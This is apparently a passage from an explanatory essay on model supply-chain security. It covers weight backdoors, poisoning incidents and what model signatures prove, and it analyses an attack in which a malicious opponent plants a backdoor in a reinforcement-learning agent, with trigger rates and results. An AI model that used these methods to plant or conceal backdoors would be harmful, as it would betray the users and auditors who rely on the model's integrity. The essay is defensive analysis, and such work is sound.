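- Attackers submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

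All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which let outsiders influence their training. None of the descriptions mentions a secret trigger. The attackers spoiled the model's behaviour in general or for one kind of input, and anyone could exploit the result.

BadNets (2017) trained an image classifier to misread stop signs with a yellow square on them. EvilModel (2021) also changed a network's weights, but it did so to hide malware in their least significant bits. At one byte per weight, a model with ten million weights can carry ten megabytes. The network doesn't run the malware, and other software has to extract it first, so EvilModel doesn't give anyone control over the model's answers.

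Verma and Patel also include a 2023 case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to their summary, weaknesses in online container registries led to backdoored models being distributed through trusted channels. They name no victim and don't say whether the backdoor was in the weights or the surrounding code, so the case isn't clear evidence that anyone has used a weight backdoor in a real attack. Also in 2023, the security company Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation in Hugging Face's systems, which could have allowed tampering.

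An autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of changes to public models when it disclosed the breach, although its investigation was still open.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone using a deliberately planted weight backdoor against a real victim, but that doesn't show it has never happened. Scanners can find malicious code, which can also leave traces such as network connections, but a backdoor in the weights may never be discovered if its owner uses it rarely and the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

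### What a signature on a model proves

Digital signatures can stop some of these attacks. The publisher runs the model file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint. The user recalculates the fingerprint from the downloaded file and checks the signature against it. Changing even one weight, say from 0.26 to 0.27, gives a completely different fingerprint, so the check fails.

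A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key approved this exact file. It protects the user from anyone without the key who alters the file later. A plain checksum on the download page gives less protection, because someone who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum too.

The signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. It is valid even if Snoogle signs a backdoored classifier, or if an honest developer signs a model that an insider has changed or that was trained on poisoned data. The signature also doesn't prove that the publisher is who the user thinks it is. An impostor called "Snoog1e" can sign models with its own key, so the bank needs a reliable way to find out which key belongs to the real company.

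The signature also covers only the files the publisher included. According to Verma and Patel, publishers rarely sign models, and when they do, the signature doesn't always cover the weights or the software the model needs. Signed weights are of limited use if the program that loads them is unsigned.

Users often lose the protection of a signature when they change the model. Compressing a signed model produces a new file that the original signature doesn't match. If someone else compressed the model, the user has to trust that person's signature or compress the original again.

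Signing still helps the bank against a dishonest trainer, because Snoogle can't easily deny having delivered the file if someone finds a backdoor in it. Verma and Patel also recommend that platforms keep a permanent public log of uploads. Customers could then check that they all received the same model, which would make it harder for a publisher to give one of them a different version.

A proposed standard would add records to the fingerprint, including the sources of the training data, the fine-tuning history and the results of tests for triggers. Signing these records would show who made the claims, but the bank would still need a proof of training or some other check to know whether the claims are true.

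### Corrupting a model by playing against it

A supplier can plant a backdoor without touching the victim's data files, code or weights. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Developers sometimes train such agents by having them play against downloaded agents. In the attack, one of these opponents is malicious.

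Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning usually let the adversary read or change the victim's observations, rewards or strategy. Liu and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because an adversary with so much access would hardly need a backdoor. Their opponent can only see the game and make legal moves. It switches between four modes:

1. It normally plays to win.
2. Every so often, it performs the trigger, which is to do nothing for four steps.
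3. It then watches how the victim responds. A separately trained detector works out the victim's actions from changes in the game.
4. If the victim gives the response that the adversary wants, the opponent plays to lose for a while. Otherwise it goes back to playing to win.

In Pong, for example, the attacker wants the victim to stand still for four steps. The victim learns that it gets easy points by standing still after its opponent does. Once the developer deploys the agent, any opponent who knows the trick can pause to make the victim freeze, then take advantage of it.

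The researchers tested the attack on three Atari games, injecting triggers with a probability of 3% during training. The table gives results for one of their two training algorithms. CNN and LSTM are types of network, and the LSTM has a longer memory. The last three columns give the victim's average score when the opponent spends 0%, 10% or 30% of its time on triggers.

| Game and network | Trigger success | Score, no triggers | Score, 10% triggers | Score, 30% triggers |
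|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90% and a loss of 80% of the score, are its best results. With the other algorithm, the success rate was as low as 31.4%. Losses above 80% required the opponent to spend about a third of its time on triggers, which a spectator might well notice.

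The backdoor can also make the agent perform worse when no trigger is present. In Pong with a CNN, the average score without triggers was 18.9 for a clean agent and 15.3 for the backdoored one. Liu and colleagues argue that such differences are within the normal range for training, so a developer who had never trained a clean agent might not suspect anything. The adversary could also have avoided almost all of this loss by using a trigger probability of 1%, which gave a score of 18.8 and a trigger that still worked 33.4% of the time.

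In Boxing, an attack that directly writes the victim's strategy had a success rate of 93.6%, compared with 91.3% for the malicious opponent, so full access to the victim gave almost no advantage, at least in this game. Further training against normal opponents didn't reliably remove the backdoor. In Surround, 128,000 additional steps reduced the success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

For this attack, the opponent has to keep track of its score and switch between modes, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. The attacker would have to supply some ordinary code with the opponent, and a developer who read that code might see that the agent sometimes loses on purpose. Anyone who learns that the trigger is a four-step pause can use it.

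The study criticizes white-box assumptions about the attacker's access during training. This criticism is fair for an outsider, who normally can't rewrite the victim's rewards, but it doesn't apply to Snoogle, which has full access while it trains the model. Snoogle loses that access on delivery and needs a backdoor because it wants some control afterward. The study also isn't relevant to white-box undetectability, which concerns what the buyer can find in the finished weights.

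### Why use cryptography when simpler attacks work?

For most adversaries today, a cryptographic backdoor would be unnecessary work. An uploader who can persuade people to run a program can steal their passwords without using any cryptography. Verma and Patel say that organisations usually test models for accuracy on the intended task and seldom look for triggers. An ordinary backdoor is hidden well enough from such users. Even users who run detectors can miss attacks that have no proof of undetectability, as the experiments with fine-tuning and compression showed.

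The collision and Fourier backdoors also work only in networks with a frozen random layer, and the Fourier key is no better than what outsiders can find for themselves. An adversary who only wants a model to give a wrong answer would usually do better with a simpler method.

However, a careful buyer can often counter the simpler methods by refusing to run a model's code, comparing a downloaded file with the publisher's copy, or compressing the model without outside help. None of these precautions helps if the original trainer is dishonest. Vassilev and colleagues note that a small number of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers build on) support a wide range of applications. One dishonest trainer, or one insider at an honest one, could therefore reach a very large number of users. Such an adversary would also have the expertise and the motive to make a backdoor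 hard to find.

Vassilev and colleagues write that undetectable backdoors of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described would, "if proven practical", pose significant challenges for managing the supply chain and make it more important to prevent insider threats. They call these backdoors information-theoretically (that is, statistically) undetectable, but Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees are only computational. If somebody found an efficient way to detect Gaussian pancakes, auditors could use it to find the backdoors in old Fourier models.

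I'd put the cryptographic threat well below malicious code for someone who downloads a model to try it out.

The order is different for a bank that relies on a single trainer and plans to protect itself by inspecting the weights. It can rule out malicious code by loading only the weights, but no known inspection of them can rule out every backdoor the trainer might have inserted.
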